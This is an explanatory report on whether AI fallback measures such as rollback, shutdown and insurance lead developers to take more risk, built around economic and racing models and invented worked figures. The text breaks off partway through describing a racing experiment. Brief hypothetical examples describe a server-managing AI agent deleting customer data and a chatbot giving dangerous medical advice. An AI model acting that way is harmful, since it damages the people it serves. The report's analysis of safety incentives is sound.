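# Risk compensation and moral hazard from measures that make AI failures less severe

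## What is the worry about softening AI failures?

Risk compensation and moral hazard are two ways in which protection against a loss can lead people to take more risk. Researchers have studied them mostly in drivers, insurance buyers, and banks, but the same concern applies to AI developers. Some safety measures limit the damage from an AI failure without making the failure less likely. Such measures might encourage developers to release riskier systems or spend less on preventing failures, which might cancel some or all of the measures' benefit.

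Suppose a company builds an AI agent that manages its customers' servers. The agent occasionally deletes things it should have kept, so the engineers plan three more months of testing. Then another team builds a tool that restores any server to its state of an hour earlier. After a bad error, a customer now loses an hour's work instead of ten years of records. If the company sticks to its testing plan, customers are safer. But a manager might reasonably decide that the tool has made the testing less urgent, and release the agent next week. Customers then suffer more errors, but milder ones, and it is unclear whether they are better off overall.

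### Probability, severity and expected harm

The expected harm from a failure is its probability multiplied by its severity, which is how much harm it does if it happens. A failure that has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $1 billion has an expected harm of $10 million a year. *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* (Lin 2013), a law article on large-scale schemes to counter climate change, gives probability times severity as the conventional definition of risk.

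Prevention is work that makes a failure less likely, and a fallback is a measure that makes the failure less severe if it happens. Developers tend to call both safeguards, a word that covers anything they add to a model or its release to prevent or limit harm.

Whether a measure counts as prevention or a fallback depends on which event is called the failure. The restore tool doesn't stop the agent from deleting files, so it is a fallback if the failure is the deletion, but it is prevention if the failure is the permanent loss of the files. For AI, the natural choice is to treat the system's harmful act, or a person's successful misuse of the system, as the failure, and to count anything that limits the consequences afterward as a fallback.

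### Kinds of fallback

The simplest measures for making AI failures less severe are shutdown and rollback. For example, a developer might notice that last week's update has made its chatbot give dangerous medical advice, withdraw the update and restore the earlier version. People who have already read the advice may still be harmed, but the withdrawn version can't give it to anyone else.

A developer can also route risky requests to a weaker model. For example, when a user asks how to culture a virus, the developer's software can pass the question to a model that is less capable in biology. If the user tricks that model into answering, the answer will be less useful to an attacker. Routing is also partly prevention, since some dangerous exchanges never take place.

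Society's preparedness is largely outside the developer's control. An electricity company trains its staff to run the grid manually in case an AI-assisted cyberattack disables the control software. A health ministry builds the capacity to make vaccines quickly in case someone uses AI to design a pathogen.

Insurance and compensation soften a failure by paying the people it harmed, without reducing the physical damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, includes catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pass part of a very large loss to investors. It also describes a liability rule under which, if a disaster bankrupted the developer responsible, the rest of the industry would pay what that developer could not.

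The last kind of measure addresses s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Some researchers want to design AI systems so that even a complete loss of control would not lead to vast suffering. For instance, a developer might avoid training a system on goals that would become cruel if a small error reversed them. Lukas Gloor, who writes on s-risks, proposed such measures under the name "fail-safe".

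### Risk compensation, moral hazard and crowding out

People use these terms loosely, and often use "moral hazard" for all three. The differences matter because the cures differ.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an act has become less dangerous. For example, a driver wearing a seat belt might take a bend a little faster. The economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules made the idea famous. James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, described the hypothesis as the claim that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a critique of the AI industry's approach to safety, applies the seat-belt comparison to AI and warns that safety features can just as well lead operators to behave more riskily. The manager who released the server agent early is an example. The company may still pay for every error the agent makes,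 but each error now costs little enough that the company can tolerate more of them.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Lin's example is a shopkeeper with theft insurance who leaves the door unlocked while he steps into the back office. The insurance changes only who pays if the goods are stolen. An AI developer would act like the shopkeeper if it skipped expensive tests because it knew that the rest of the industry would cover any claims beyond its own assets. Moral hazard can also arise without formal insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes moral hazard to government "by default". This could happen because a state that will step in after any sufficiently large disaster is in effect providing free insurance.

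Crowding out means doing less prevention because others have already supplied protection. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, recall the old worry that Benjamin Franklin's fire brigade in Philadelphia might lead citizens to stop taking precautions against fire. Similarly, once the health ministry has built its rapid vaccine capacity, an AI developer might conclude that its own filter against questions about pathogens is no longer worth the cost of maintaining. The developer would then be doing less prevention than it otherwise would have, even if it released nothing bolder than before.

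*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a mathematical model of states racing to deploy a dangerous technology, distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard. It attributes risk compensation to a lower probability that a given action will cause harm, and moral hazard to a shift of the harm from the decision-maker to another party. It credits the distinction to *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation Concern* (Reynolds, 2015). The definition of risk compensation mentions only probability because the technology in the model becomes safer by becoming less likely to cause a disaster. A fallback makes failures less severe, but the same reasoning applies, since lowering either the probability or the severity of harm makes a given action less dangerous.

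Writers on geoengineering disagree about which of these terms fits their subject, and several reject "moral hazard". Reynolds (2014) called insurance economics, the source of the term, "a weak model" for the climate case. One reason, according to Lin, is that moral hazard assumes two parties with partly opposed interests, such as an insurer and a customer, while a society that engineers the climate to protect itself is to some extent both. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, prefer "risk compensation" when the same person adopts the protective technology and then decides how much risk to run. They add that the situation is closer to moral hazard when a public body decides whether to provide the protection.

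That gives a rule of thumb for AI. If a developer builds its own rollback tool and pays for its own errors, any extra risk it takes is risk compensation, whereas a government compensation fund could create moral hazard.

Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, trace the term "moral hazard" to nineteenth-century insurance and quote a writer of 1885 who already found in it "rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception". Some insurers used it to mean arson for profit, others carelessness. Economists later settled on changes in behaviour that insurance causes and the insurer cannot detect, without implying wrongdoing. A standard case is an owner who declines to install a costly fire-protection system because the building is insured, even if he would never burn it down. Lin notes that the effect is strong only when the insured person controls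 how much care to take and money can make up for the loss. Theft insurance can fully compensate a shopkeeper, but an insured driver still has good reason to drive carefully because no payment can make up for a broken spine.

A single fallback can set off all three responses. Suppose a government promises emergency repair teams and compensation after any large AI-assisted cyberattack. The repair teams reduce the damage, which invites risk compensation. The payouts shift the cost to taxpayers, which invites moral hazard. A developer may also decide that, with repair teams available, it can have a smaller security department, which is crowding out. Making the developer repay the taxpayers would deal with the moral hazard but not the risk compensation, because the repair teams would still reduce the damage it expects to pay for.

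### How much of the benefit survives

The offset is the share of a measure's benefit that the change in behaviour cancels. The failure described earlier has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If nobody changes their behaviour, a fallback that halves the cost reduces expected harm by $5 million a year. The table shows what happens if the developer does change its behaviour. The figures are invented, and the results are the report's own calculation.

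| Response to the fallback | Yearly probability | Cost of a failure | Expected harm per year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $500 million | $5 million | 0% |
| Somewhat riskier releases | 1.5% | $500 million | $7.5 million | 50% (partial) |
| Riskier releases | 2% | $500 million | $10 million | 100% (full) |
| Much riskier releases | 3% | $500 million | $15 million | 200% (more than full) |
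| More caution | 0.8% | $500 million | $4 million | −20% |

If extra risk-taking offsets part of the fallback's benefit, the fallback still reduces expected harm, but by less than its designers hoped. If it offsets the whole benefit, expected harm is unchanged. If it more than offsets the benefit, the fallback increases expected harm.

People do argue for the last row, though it may look odd. Wagner and Merk compare geoengineering to statins, which doctors prescribe against heart disease. Some patients exercise a bit less once they start taking statins, while others are so shocked by the first prescription that they finally take up exercise. A government drill for an AI-caused blackout could conceivably make the companies that watch it either less careful or more careful.

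The psychologist Gerald Wilde's well-known theory of risk homeostasis predicts a full offset as a general rule. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, Wilde (1982) argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk a population is willing to accept. *Accident Models* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of health and safety, compares this level to the setting on a thermostat. If someone opens a window, the room cools for a while, then the heating brings it back to the set temperature. Similarly, drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept, and speed up or slow down until the two match. In this theory, new brakes or wider lanes can change the accident rate only until drivers notice the difference. A lasting change requires altering how much risk people want to take.

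The entry's main illustration is a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette. If concern for health was all that limited their smoking, smokers would smoke twice as many, and each would face the same risk of death as before. Fewer people would quit and more would start, so deaths from smoking would rise. The theory predicts that people would then cut down on other unhealthy habits, leaving the total death rate from lifestyle about the same. The offset is therefore full for a single smoker, more than full for smoking as a whole, and full again across all habits. Anyone measuring an offset first has to decide where to draw the boundary, which for AI could be around one model, one company or the whole industry.

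Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than risk compensation, so evidence of compensation does not establish homeostasis. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes the two. Risk compensation is an observable pattern in which one behaviour that lowers a danger leads to another that raises it. Homeostasis is a proposed mental mechanism that would explain this pattern, and it responds to perceived risk, which can differ from actual risk. If a developer aims for a fixed level of risk and believes its rollback tool catches nine errors in ten when it catches only five, it will end up with more risk than it aimed for, and the risk it adds will more than cancel the tool's benefit.

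People also gain something when they offset a safety measure by taking more risk. A driver who responds to better brakes by driving faster gets home sooner, and a developer who releases early has a product to sell. Expected harm doesn't include these gains. With AI, though, the developer may collect the revenue from an early release while other people bear much of the added risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in reducing them.

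All of this assumes that the developer is holding back, for safety's sake, from building or releasing things it otherwise would. A company that already releases everything as fast as it can has no such restraint to relax, though it could still cut its prevention work.

### Why fallbacks are harder to judge than prevention

Suppose a developer improves its testing, which makes failures rarer, and then takes more risks, which makes them more common again. As long as the failures stay about equally bad, both effects show up in the number of failures, so comparing the counts before and after shows whether the testing achieved anything.

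A fallback makes each failure less severe, but the response to it makes failures more likely. A critic who counts failures will find more of them and may conclude that the fallback backfired. The developer can truthfully reply that each failure now does half the damage. In the table, failures are more frequent and half as damaging in both the 1.5% and 3% probability rows, but compared with having no fallback, expected harm is a quarter lower in the first and 50% higher in the second.

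## When does a fallback raise expected harm instead of lowering it?

In the invented example above, a fallback halved the harm from a failure, so expected harm rose only when failures became more than twice as likely. In general, if a fallback leaves a fraction s of the original severity, expected harm rises when the probability of failure exceeds 1/s times its original value. If the fallback cuts severity by 90%, failures must become more than ten times as likely before expected harm rises, but if it cuts severity by only 10%, a little over an 11% increase in their probability is enough.

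The starting probability matters too, since no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of causing a particular disaster, and a fallback would remove 80% of the damage. The probability would have to reach 150% to cancel the benefit, so this fallback reduces expected harm however carelessly the developer responds. But if the developer had been keeping the system off the market, it had no chance of causing the disaster, so a fallback that leads to its release raises expected harm unless it removes all the damage.

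This break-even rule gives the size of the response that would cancel the benefit. Predicting the response requires explaining why the developer was holding back. The simplest case is a single developer with no rivals.

### A model of one developer

The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, built a small model of this case. A developer releases an AI system, which either causes an existential catastrophe straight away (everyone dies, say) or turns out to be safe. The model has three quantities:

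- S is the amount of safety work behind the system.
- C is how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. One unit of C is whatever adds one unit of value for the developer.
- k is how much better the developer considers life without AI than the catastrophe.

In this model, a catastrophe has a value of 0, life without AI has a value of k, and a safe release has a value of C + k, where C is the AI's capability. The probability of survival is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work and e is about 2.718. More capability lowers this probability and more safety work raises it, but doubling both leaves it unchanged because it depends only on their ratio. Safety work here makes a catastrophe less likely but not less severe, so it is prevention rather than a fallback.

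The developer picks the C that gives the highest expected value, which is the probability of survival times (C + k). Take S = 10 and k = 4. If the developer releases nothing, it gets 4 for certain. At C = 2 it has an 82% chance of getting 6, for an expected value of 4.9. At C = 6 it has a 55% chance of getting 10, for an expected value of 5.5, and at C = 10 it has a 37% chance of getting 14, for an expected value of 5.2. The best choice is C = 6.

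In general, the developer chooses capability C = S − k, or releases nothing if S is smaller than k. Adding capability raises the value of a safe outcome at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability while the first rate is larger, and stops when the two are equal.

The table applies the formula with k = 4. The last column adds a limit discussed below. The figures are this report's own calculations.

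| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Probability of survival | Survival if C cannot exceed 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 6 | 55% | 55% |
| 20 | 16 | 45% | 74% |
| 60 | 56 | 39% | 90% |

In the third column, the chance of survival always falls as safety work increases. When safety work doubles from 10 to 20, survival would rise from 55% to 74% if the developer kept C at 6. Instead, the developer raises C to 16 and survival falls to 45%, so the increase in C offsets about 150% of the gain from the extra safety work.

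The developer's expected value rises from 4.1 at S = 5 to 9.0 at S = 20, so its choice isn't a mistake. Trammell explains the result by treating safety work as a cut in the "price" of capability, meaning the probability of survival the developer gives up to get it. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper may buy more carrots and more potatoes, or more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, when safety work lowers this price, a developer may choose so much more capability that its probability of survival falls.

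Whether safety work raises or lowers the chance of survival depends on k. If k is zero, the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does, which is a full offset. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the developer would rather risk everything than go without AI. Trammell considers a positive k more typical, and in that case the offset is more than full, so safety work lowers the chance of survival.

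### Why restraint decides the size of the offset

These results depend on the strong assumption that more capability is always worth having. In practice, customers only want so much capability, and computing power costs money, so Trammell also considers a developer that cannot usefully go beyond some maximum capability C.

In the last column of the table, that maximum is 6. The developer reaches it when S is 10 and can no longer convert safety into capability, so further safety work raises the chance of survival. The chance of survival therefore follows a U shape as safety work increases. Survival is certain while the system is too dangerous to release, becomes less likely once release is attractive, and becomes more likely again after the developer reaches the maximum.

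Aviation has followed roughly this path. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much safer. A more reckless pilot would have saved passengers little more than a few minutes and a small part of the ticket price. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) had earlier discussed the same worry about AI in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, calling it "the dangerous valley problem".

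Whether a fallback raises expected harm depends on the developer's restraint, meaning how far safety concerns keep it from its limit. A racing driver shows a lot of restraint in this sense, because driving a little faster can win the race and fear of a crash stops the driver from doing so. An airline pilot gains almost nothing from flying recklessly, so there is little restraint for a safety improvement to remove.

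Trammell uses heroin as a thought experiment about extreme restraint. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, presumably because its dangers put most people off. If someone made heroin as safe as alcohol, it might well become more popular than alcohol and kill more people than alcohol does now, because the increase in users would outweigh the lower risk to each one.

The size of the offset depends on how much restraint AI developers have to lose. One reader replied to Trammell's post that nobody was showing "meaningful restraint" at the time, and that perhaps nobody ever would. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to grow if future systems offered enormous benefits along with enormous risks, which would make the offset grow too.

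### Softening the catastrophe

Unlike safety work, a fallback doesn't change S in this model. It makes the catastrophe less bad, which lowers k, the gap between life without AI and the catastrophe. For example, if people could survive the loss of control over an AI system in well-stocked shelters, the gap would be smaller than if everyone died.

The developer still chooses C = S − k, so a lower k means a bolder release. This is because avoiding a failure is now worth less, even though a given system is exactly as likely to fail as before.

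The next table keeps S at 10 and lowers k in steps, with no limit on C. Expected harm is k times the probability of catastrophe. Expected benefit is C times the probability that the system turns out to be safe. This extension of the model and its figures are the report's own.

| Severity (k) | Capability chosen (C) | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Net gain to the developer |
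|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 18% | 1.45 | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 36% | 1.99 | 2.87 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 8 | 55% | 1.10 | 3.59 | 2.49 |

Without a fallback, k is 10 and the developer withholds the system. A weak fallback that lowers k to 8 is enough for the developer to release it, and expected harm rises from zero to 1.45. Expected harm peaks when k is a little above 5.5. Below that point, lowering k further reduces expected harm by more than the riskier releases increase it. At k = 2, a catastrophe is more likely than not, but expected harm is lower than at k = 8.

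A fallback's effect therefore depends on where the developer starts. Suppose k is 8 and the developer has already released a system. A fallback that lowers k to 5.5 has an offset of about 220%, so it raises expected harm. One that lowers k to 2 has an offset of 68%, so about a third of its benefit remains. The fallback reduces expected harm only if it brings k below about 2.8, which means removing roughly two-thirds of the severity.

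The danger is greatest when the fallback leads the developer to release a system it would otherwise have withheld. The withheld system posed no expected harm, so releasing it adds some unless the fallback is perfect. But this happens only near the threshold for release. If the catastrophe is so bad that k is 15, a fallback that lowers k to 11 has no effect, because the developer still releases nothing.

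A limit on capability can also prevent this offset. Suppose C can't usefully exceed 2, and k is 8. The developer is already at that limit, so a fallback that lowers k to 2 doesn't change what it releases. The probability of catastrophe stays at 18%, so expected harm falls in proportion to k, from 1.45 to 0.36.

### When the extra risk is a loss

The last column of the table keeps rising, even in the rows where expected harm rises. It must rise for a developer that judges the risks correctly and bears all the harm itself, because that developer could keep its plans unchanged when a fallback becomes available and still benefit from a less severe catastrophe. If it releases something riskier instead, it must expect to do even better that way.

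A critic of a fallback therefore has to show more than a rise in expected harm. The extra risk can be a real loss in three main ways.

First, other people may bear the harm. Suppose outsiders suffer as much from a catastrophe as the developer does and get none of the benefit. At k = 8, the developer gains 0.19 but the outsiders lose 1.45, so together they are 1.26 worse off than if the system had not been released. At k = 5.5, they are 1.12 worse off. They are better off together only at k = 2, by 1.39, and even then the outsiders lose. These figures are also this report's own calculations. A scheme that protects the developer without reducing the damage would be worse, because the developer would respond to a lower k while the outsiders still faced the original k.

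Second, the developer may overrate the fallback. Suppose the developer believes that a new emergency shutdown system has reduced k from 8 to 2, but the system doesn't work and k is still 8. The developer raises C from 2 to 8. By the report's own calculation, expected harm roughly triples, from 1.45 to 4.41, and the developer is worse off than if it had released nothing.

Parents may have overrated the safety caps on medicine bottles. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi 1985) found no downward shift in poisoning rates for the products that had caps. The article attributes this partly to a "lulling effect", in which parents became less careful and, for instance, left the caps off. Poisonings from related products without caps went up. An AI company could make a similar mistake if a good rollback tool for one product made its engineers less careful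 with another product that had no such tool.

Overconfidence doesn't always make the offset larger. Trammell considers a developer that always believes it has twice as much safety work as it really does. With k = 4 and S = 5, it would choose C = 6 rather than 1, and its chance of survival would be 30% rather than 82%. Whether additional safety work raises or lowers survival still depends only on the sign of k. The offset grows if the developer exaggerates the improvement, for example by treating a doubling of safety work as a quadrupling, and shrinks if the developer underrates it.

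The remedy depends on which of these two conditions is more common. One reader of Trammell's post thought that AI companies and outside safety researchers disagree mostly about the facts rather than about what they want. Trammell suspected that their preferences differ too, since some people care mainly about the next few decades and others about the very long run. Better evidence about how well a fallback works would remove much of the problem if the reader is right, but it would not be enough if companies knowingly accept risks on other people's behalf.

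The third condition is rivalry between developers. A developer without competitors can stay as cautious as before when a fallback is added, but one with competitors may have to match their riskier releases, which leaves none of them better off. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, which introduces an interactive model of such competition, names risk compensation as one reason safety breakthroughs may fail to make AI systems safer.

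### Changing the assumptions

All the numbers so far come from one formula for the probability of survival, which Trammell chose because it makes the algebra easy. A reader objected that some uses of AI pose no threat of catastrophe, while in the formula any C above zero carries some risk. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the highest level of capability that is still perfectly safe, so that "releasing nothing" means releasing nothing dangerous.

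Trammell also tried a formula in which risk starts very small and then accelerates, with survival equal to 1 − C²/S. When k is zero, survival is two-thirds whatever S is, so the offset is still full. With k = 4, by this report's calculation, raising S from 5 to 10 to 20 lowers survival from 95% to 91% to 88%, a much gentler decline than before.

Fallbacks behave similarly under this formula. With S at 10, lowering k from 10 to 3 raises expected harm from 0.22 to 0.35, and lowering it further to 0.5 reduces expected harm to 0.14. The rise and fall therefore doesn't depend on the original formula, but the sudden jump from withholding a system to releasing it does, because under this one the developer always releases something at least slightly dangerous.

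Another formula that Trammell mentions, survival equal to S/(C + S), gives a more extreme result. The developer releases nothing while k is above S, and as much as it can once k is below S. A fallback that lowered k below S would cause the whole increase in release at once, and later fallbacks would have no offset. The three formulas all look reasonable but give very different offsets, so the model can show that an offset of more than 100% is possible, but it can't be used to estimate the offset for a real company.

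The model also simplifies the order of events by assuming that the developer sees how much safety there is before choosing C. If the developer had to commit to C before outsiders improved safety, it could not compensate, and survival would rise. Reality lies between these two cases because companies respond with a delay. A fallback for a system already in use brings its full benefit until the company changes its plans. Trammell adds that the delay makes the long-run effect hard to see, so a month without a visible response is only weak evidence that the company won't compensate.

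The model also leaves out crowding out, because the developer does no safety work of its own that it could cut.

Economic growth could raise k again after a fallback lowers it, restoring some of the developer's caution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety. In this model, k rises with wealth because people who already live well have more to lose. If growing wealth raised k from 5.5 back to 8, the developer would cut the probability of catastrophe from 36% to 18%.

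The most important assumption for fallbacks may be that a catastrophe is equally bad however capable the system is. To show what follows if this is false, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further and is hurt more. By analogy, a safety measure that postpones the first serious AI failure gives AI time to become more powerful, which makes the eventual failure worse.

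They apply the argument to fallbacks with some reservations. They don't object to ordinary fallbacks, such as an antiviral for a person whom an AI system is about to infect, unless these encourage faster development of more powerful AI. But they doubt that fallbacks can keep up as the potential damage grows, because damage can be much harder to undo than to cause. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a rock, but cancelling the ripples would take extremely precise work. Some harms, such as death, can't be undone at all.

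Cappelen and colleagues also describe two ways a fallback could do harm. It might delay the failure until systems are more powerful, or it might make the timing of the failure less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows at an increasing rate over time. Suppose the damage equals the square of the year in which the failure happens. A failure certain to come in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 9, the average is still year 5, but the expected damage is 41 units.

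Both arguments apply only if the fallback affects when failures happen, and many fallbacks don't directly. A stock of vaccines doesn't affect the date of an attack unless it changes how developers or attackers behave. A shutdown system is a more plausible case, since it could keep ending small failures early until an AI came along that it couldn't stop. The argument also assumes that a serious failure is certain, and someone who thinks good prevention might avoid one has less reason to worry about delay. Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and soften them. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so they might be a good idea overall.

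The break-even rule is stricter when failures also become more severe. Suppose a fallback halves the damage from any given system, and the developer responds with a system that is 50% more likely to fail and would do 50% more damage if it did. Neither increase is close to a doubling, but 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is 1.125, so expected harm is 12.5% higher than it was without the fallback.

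## Does competition between developers make the problem worse?

In most models, competition makes AI development more dangerous because rivals can push a developer into risks it would otherwise avoid. Its effect on the offset is less obvious, because the offset depends on how much restraint developers can still give up, and a fierce race may leave them with very little.

### How rivals can cancel a safety advance

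Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe study this problem with their safety-performance tradeoff model, in which each firm chooses how much risk of disaster to accept. A firm that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if it avoids disaster. The model represents this tradeoff as a curve of the best performance a firm can reach at each level of safety.

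Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align most AI systems and share it with every company. Each firm can then build the system it had planned with less risk, or a more capable system with the same risk as before. A firm that chooses the safer system may lose to a rival that chooses the more capable one. Modeling Cooperation, the group that turned the model into a web app, warns that this competition can erase the whole benefit of the advance.

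The process stops at what the group calls the performance boundary, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. This boundary works like the maximum capability in Trammell's single-developer model. A modest advance may only move firms closer to the boundary, while a large one takes them to it with some safety left over. If firms care so little about safety that they are already at the boundary, even a small advance helps.

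Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety advance could move the boundary by encouraging researchers to develop technologies that make higher performance affordable. Firms would then take some extra risk, though probably less than if they had started far from the boundary.

This model is about the probability of a disaster. To work out what a fallback would do, we need a model that treats severity as a separate quantity. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) provides one. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the firms' total performance, so a firm with a performance of 3 beats a single rival with a performance of 1 three times in four. The winner gets 1 and the losers get 0, unless there is a disaster, in which case every firm loses d. Prevention lowers the probability of disaster, and a fallback lowers d.

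The next table shows this report's own calculations, which combine these payoffs with the survival formula from Trammell's single-developer model. They use the two firms' total performance as the capability C, leave out the cost of computing power, and set d at 1. Each firm raises its performance to S/(2 + 4d), where S is the amount of safety work, because beyond that point the better chance of winning no longer justifies the added risk.

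| Safety work (S) | Performance of each firm | Probability of disaster | Probability if neither firm can exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 12 | 2 | 28% | 28% |
| 24 | 4 | 28% | 15% |
| 48 | 8 | 28% | 8% |

Without a boundary, the firms convert every safety gain into performance, so the offset is exactly 100%. With a boundary at 2, competition cancels the safety benefit of the first doubling of safety work but not of later doublings.

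A fallback does better than prevention in this contest. If it halves d from 1 to 0.5, each firm raises its performance by half, and the probability of disaster rises from 28% to 39%. Expected harm to each firm still falls from 0.28 to 0.20, so the offset is 39%. The offset is larger when the harm from a disaster far exceeds the value of the prize, because the firms were holding back more before the fallback. For example, it is 87% when d falls from 10 to 5. The offset never reaches 100% in this contest because neither firm ever withholds its system, so a fallback can't cause a first release.

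### Can the offset be more than full?

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, a safety advance can even make a disaster more likely, but Modeling Cooperation says this happens only if the advance helps at every level of performance and the winner is determined by a particular formula. The group calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and considers the result highly unlikely in practice.

Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* is less dismissive. It treats a more than full offset as typical when the developer prefers life without AI to the catastrophe and is still far from its limit.

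The two positions are closer than they look, because Trammell's result also relies on safety work that helps across the whole range of capability. He points out that a system with no dangerous capability is already safe, so safety work has to help more capable systems more, at least on average. He also expects the offset to be only partial in most real cases, mainly because the second condition often fails. The positions still differ on how often developers will be far from their limits, which can't be determined from either model.

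### What makes rivals race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why competing labs go faster than they would under a common rule. Each lab wants to win the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that set the same pace for all of them would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%.

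Removing the contest for the prize while leaving the shared danger in place would close over 90% of that gap, or 69% in a milder scenario where the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These inputs are partly judgments and partly assumptions, so the results illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

Prevention still helps in this race. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, compared with 5% in the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. In the model, a catastrophe always wipes out everything the labs stand to gain, so only its probability varies. A fallback that saved part of those gains would give each lab less reason to slow down, and the prize, which is the main reason labs race, would be no less attractive.

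More competitors generally make the problem worse. By this report's calculation, the probability of disaster in the contest in the table rises from 28% with two firms to 49% with five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical number of firms, all of them race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to lose from achieving it.

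Competition can also slow firms down. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm may delay its release to learn from its rivals' experiments at their expense. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that decide when to stop developing a technology that could ruin them all. In this model, there is a limit to how far firms push the technology if they see immediately when a rival stops, but they can exceed that limit if they find out only after a delay.

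### A race between two hostile states

In their model of a race between states, Stafford and colleagues add the possibility that losing is itself a serious harm. Each state can deploy a risky technology now, wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a weaker version that it already understands well. If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing and the other state loses an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity. Enmity is low if the losing state can tolerate its rival's victory, and close to 1 if it finds defeat almost as bad as the disaster.

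A simplified example, which is this report's own, shows how enmity matters. Suppose a state is behind and is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys the system it has now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise it loses without a disaster. The table gives the state's expected payoff from waiting, from deploying, and from deploying after either prevention has halved the probability of disaster or a fallback has halved the damage.

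| Enmity | Wait | Deploy | Deploy, with disaster half as likely | Deploy, with disaster half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.40 |

With enmity at 0.3, the state waits at first. Either improvement leads it to deploy, so the probability of disaster rises from zero to 10% with the prevention and to 20% with the fallback. With enmity at 0.6, the state deploys with or without an improvement, so either one halves the expected harm.

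In the model, safety advances surprisingly reduce risk more reliably between bitter enemies, because hostile states are already using their most dangerous technology and an advance cannot make them any less restrained. States on better terms may be holding that technology back, and a small safety advance can lead them to use it. Hostility is still harmful overall, since higher enmity never lowers the probability of disaster in the model and often raises it.

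The original model varies the probability of a disaster and fixes its severity. The states' behaviour depends only on how bad losing is relative to a disaster, so a pure fallback that makes the disaster half as bad has the same effect on their behaviour as doubling the enmity between them. In the table, the payoffs for waiting and deploying with the milder disaster at an enmity of 0.3 are half those with the full disaster at 0.6. In this model, a fallback can therefore never make a disaster less likely and may make one more likely. Expected harm can still fall, as it does here when enmity is 0.6. The equivalence between a milder disaster and greater enmity holds as long as the milder disaster is still worse than losing.

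Stafford and colleagues also find that the trailing state can be the more dangerous one. It waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is weak, but it gambles if enmity is high and it is capable enough to have a real chance. In that second case, the shared risk falls if the trailing state catches up.

### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

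Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

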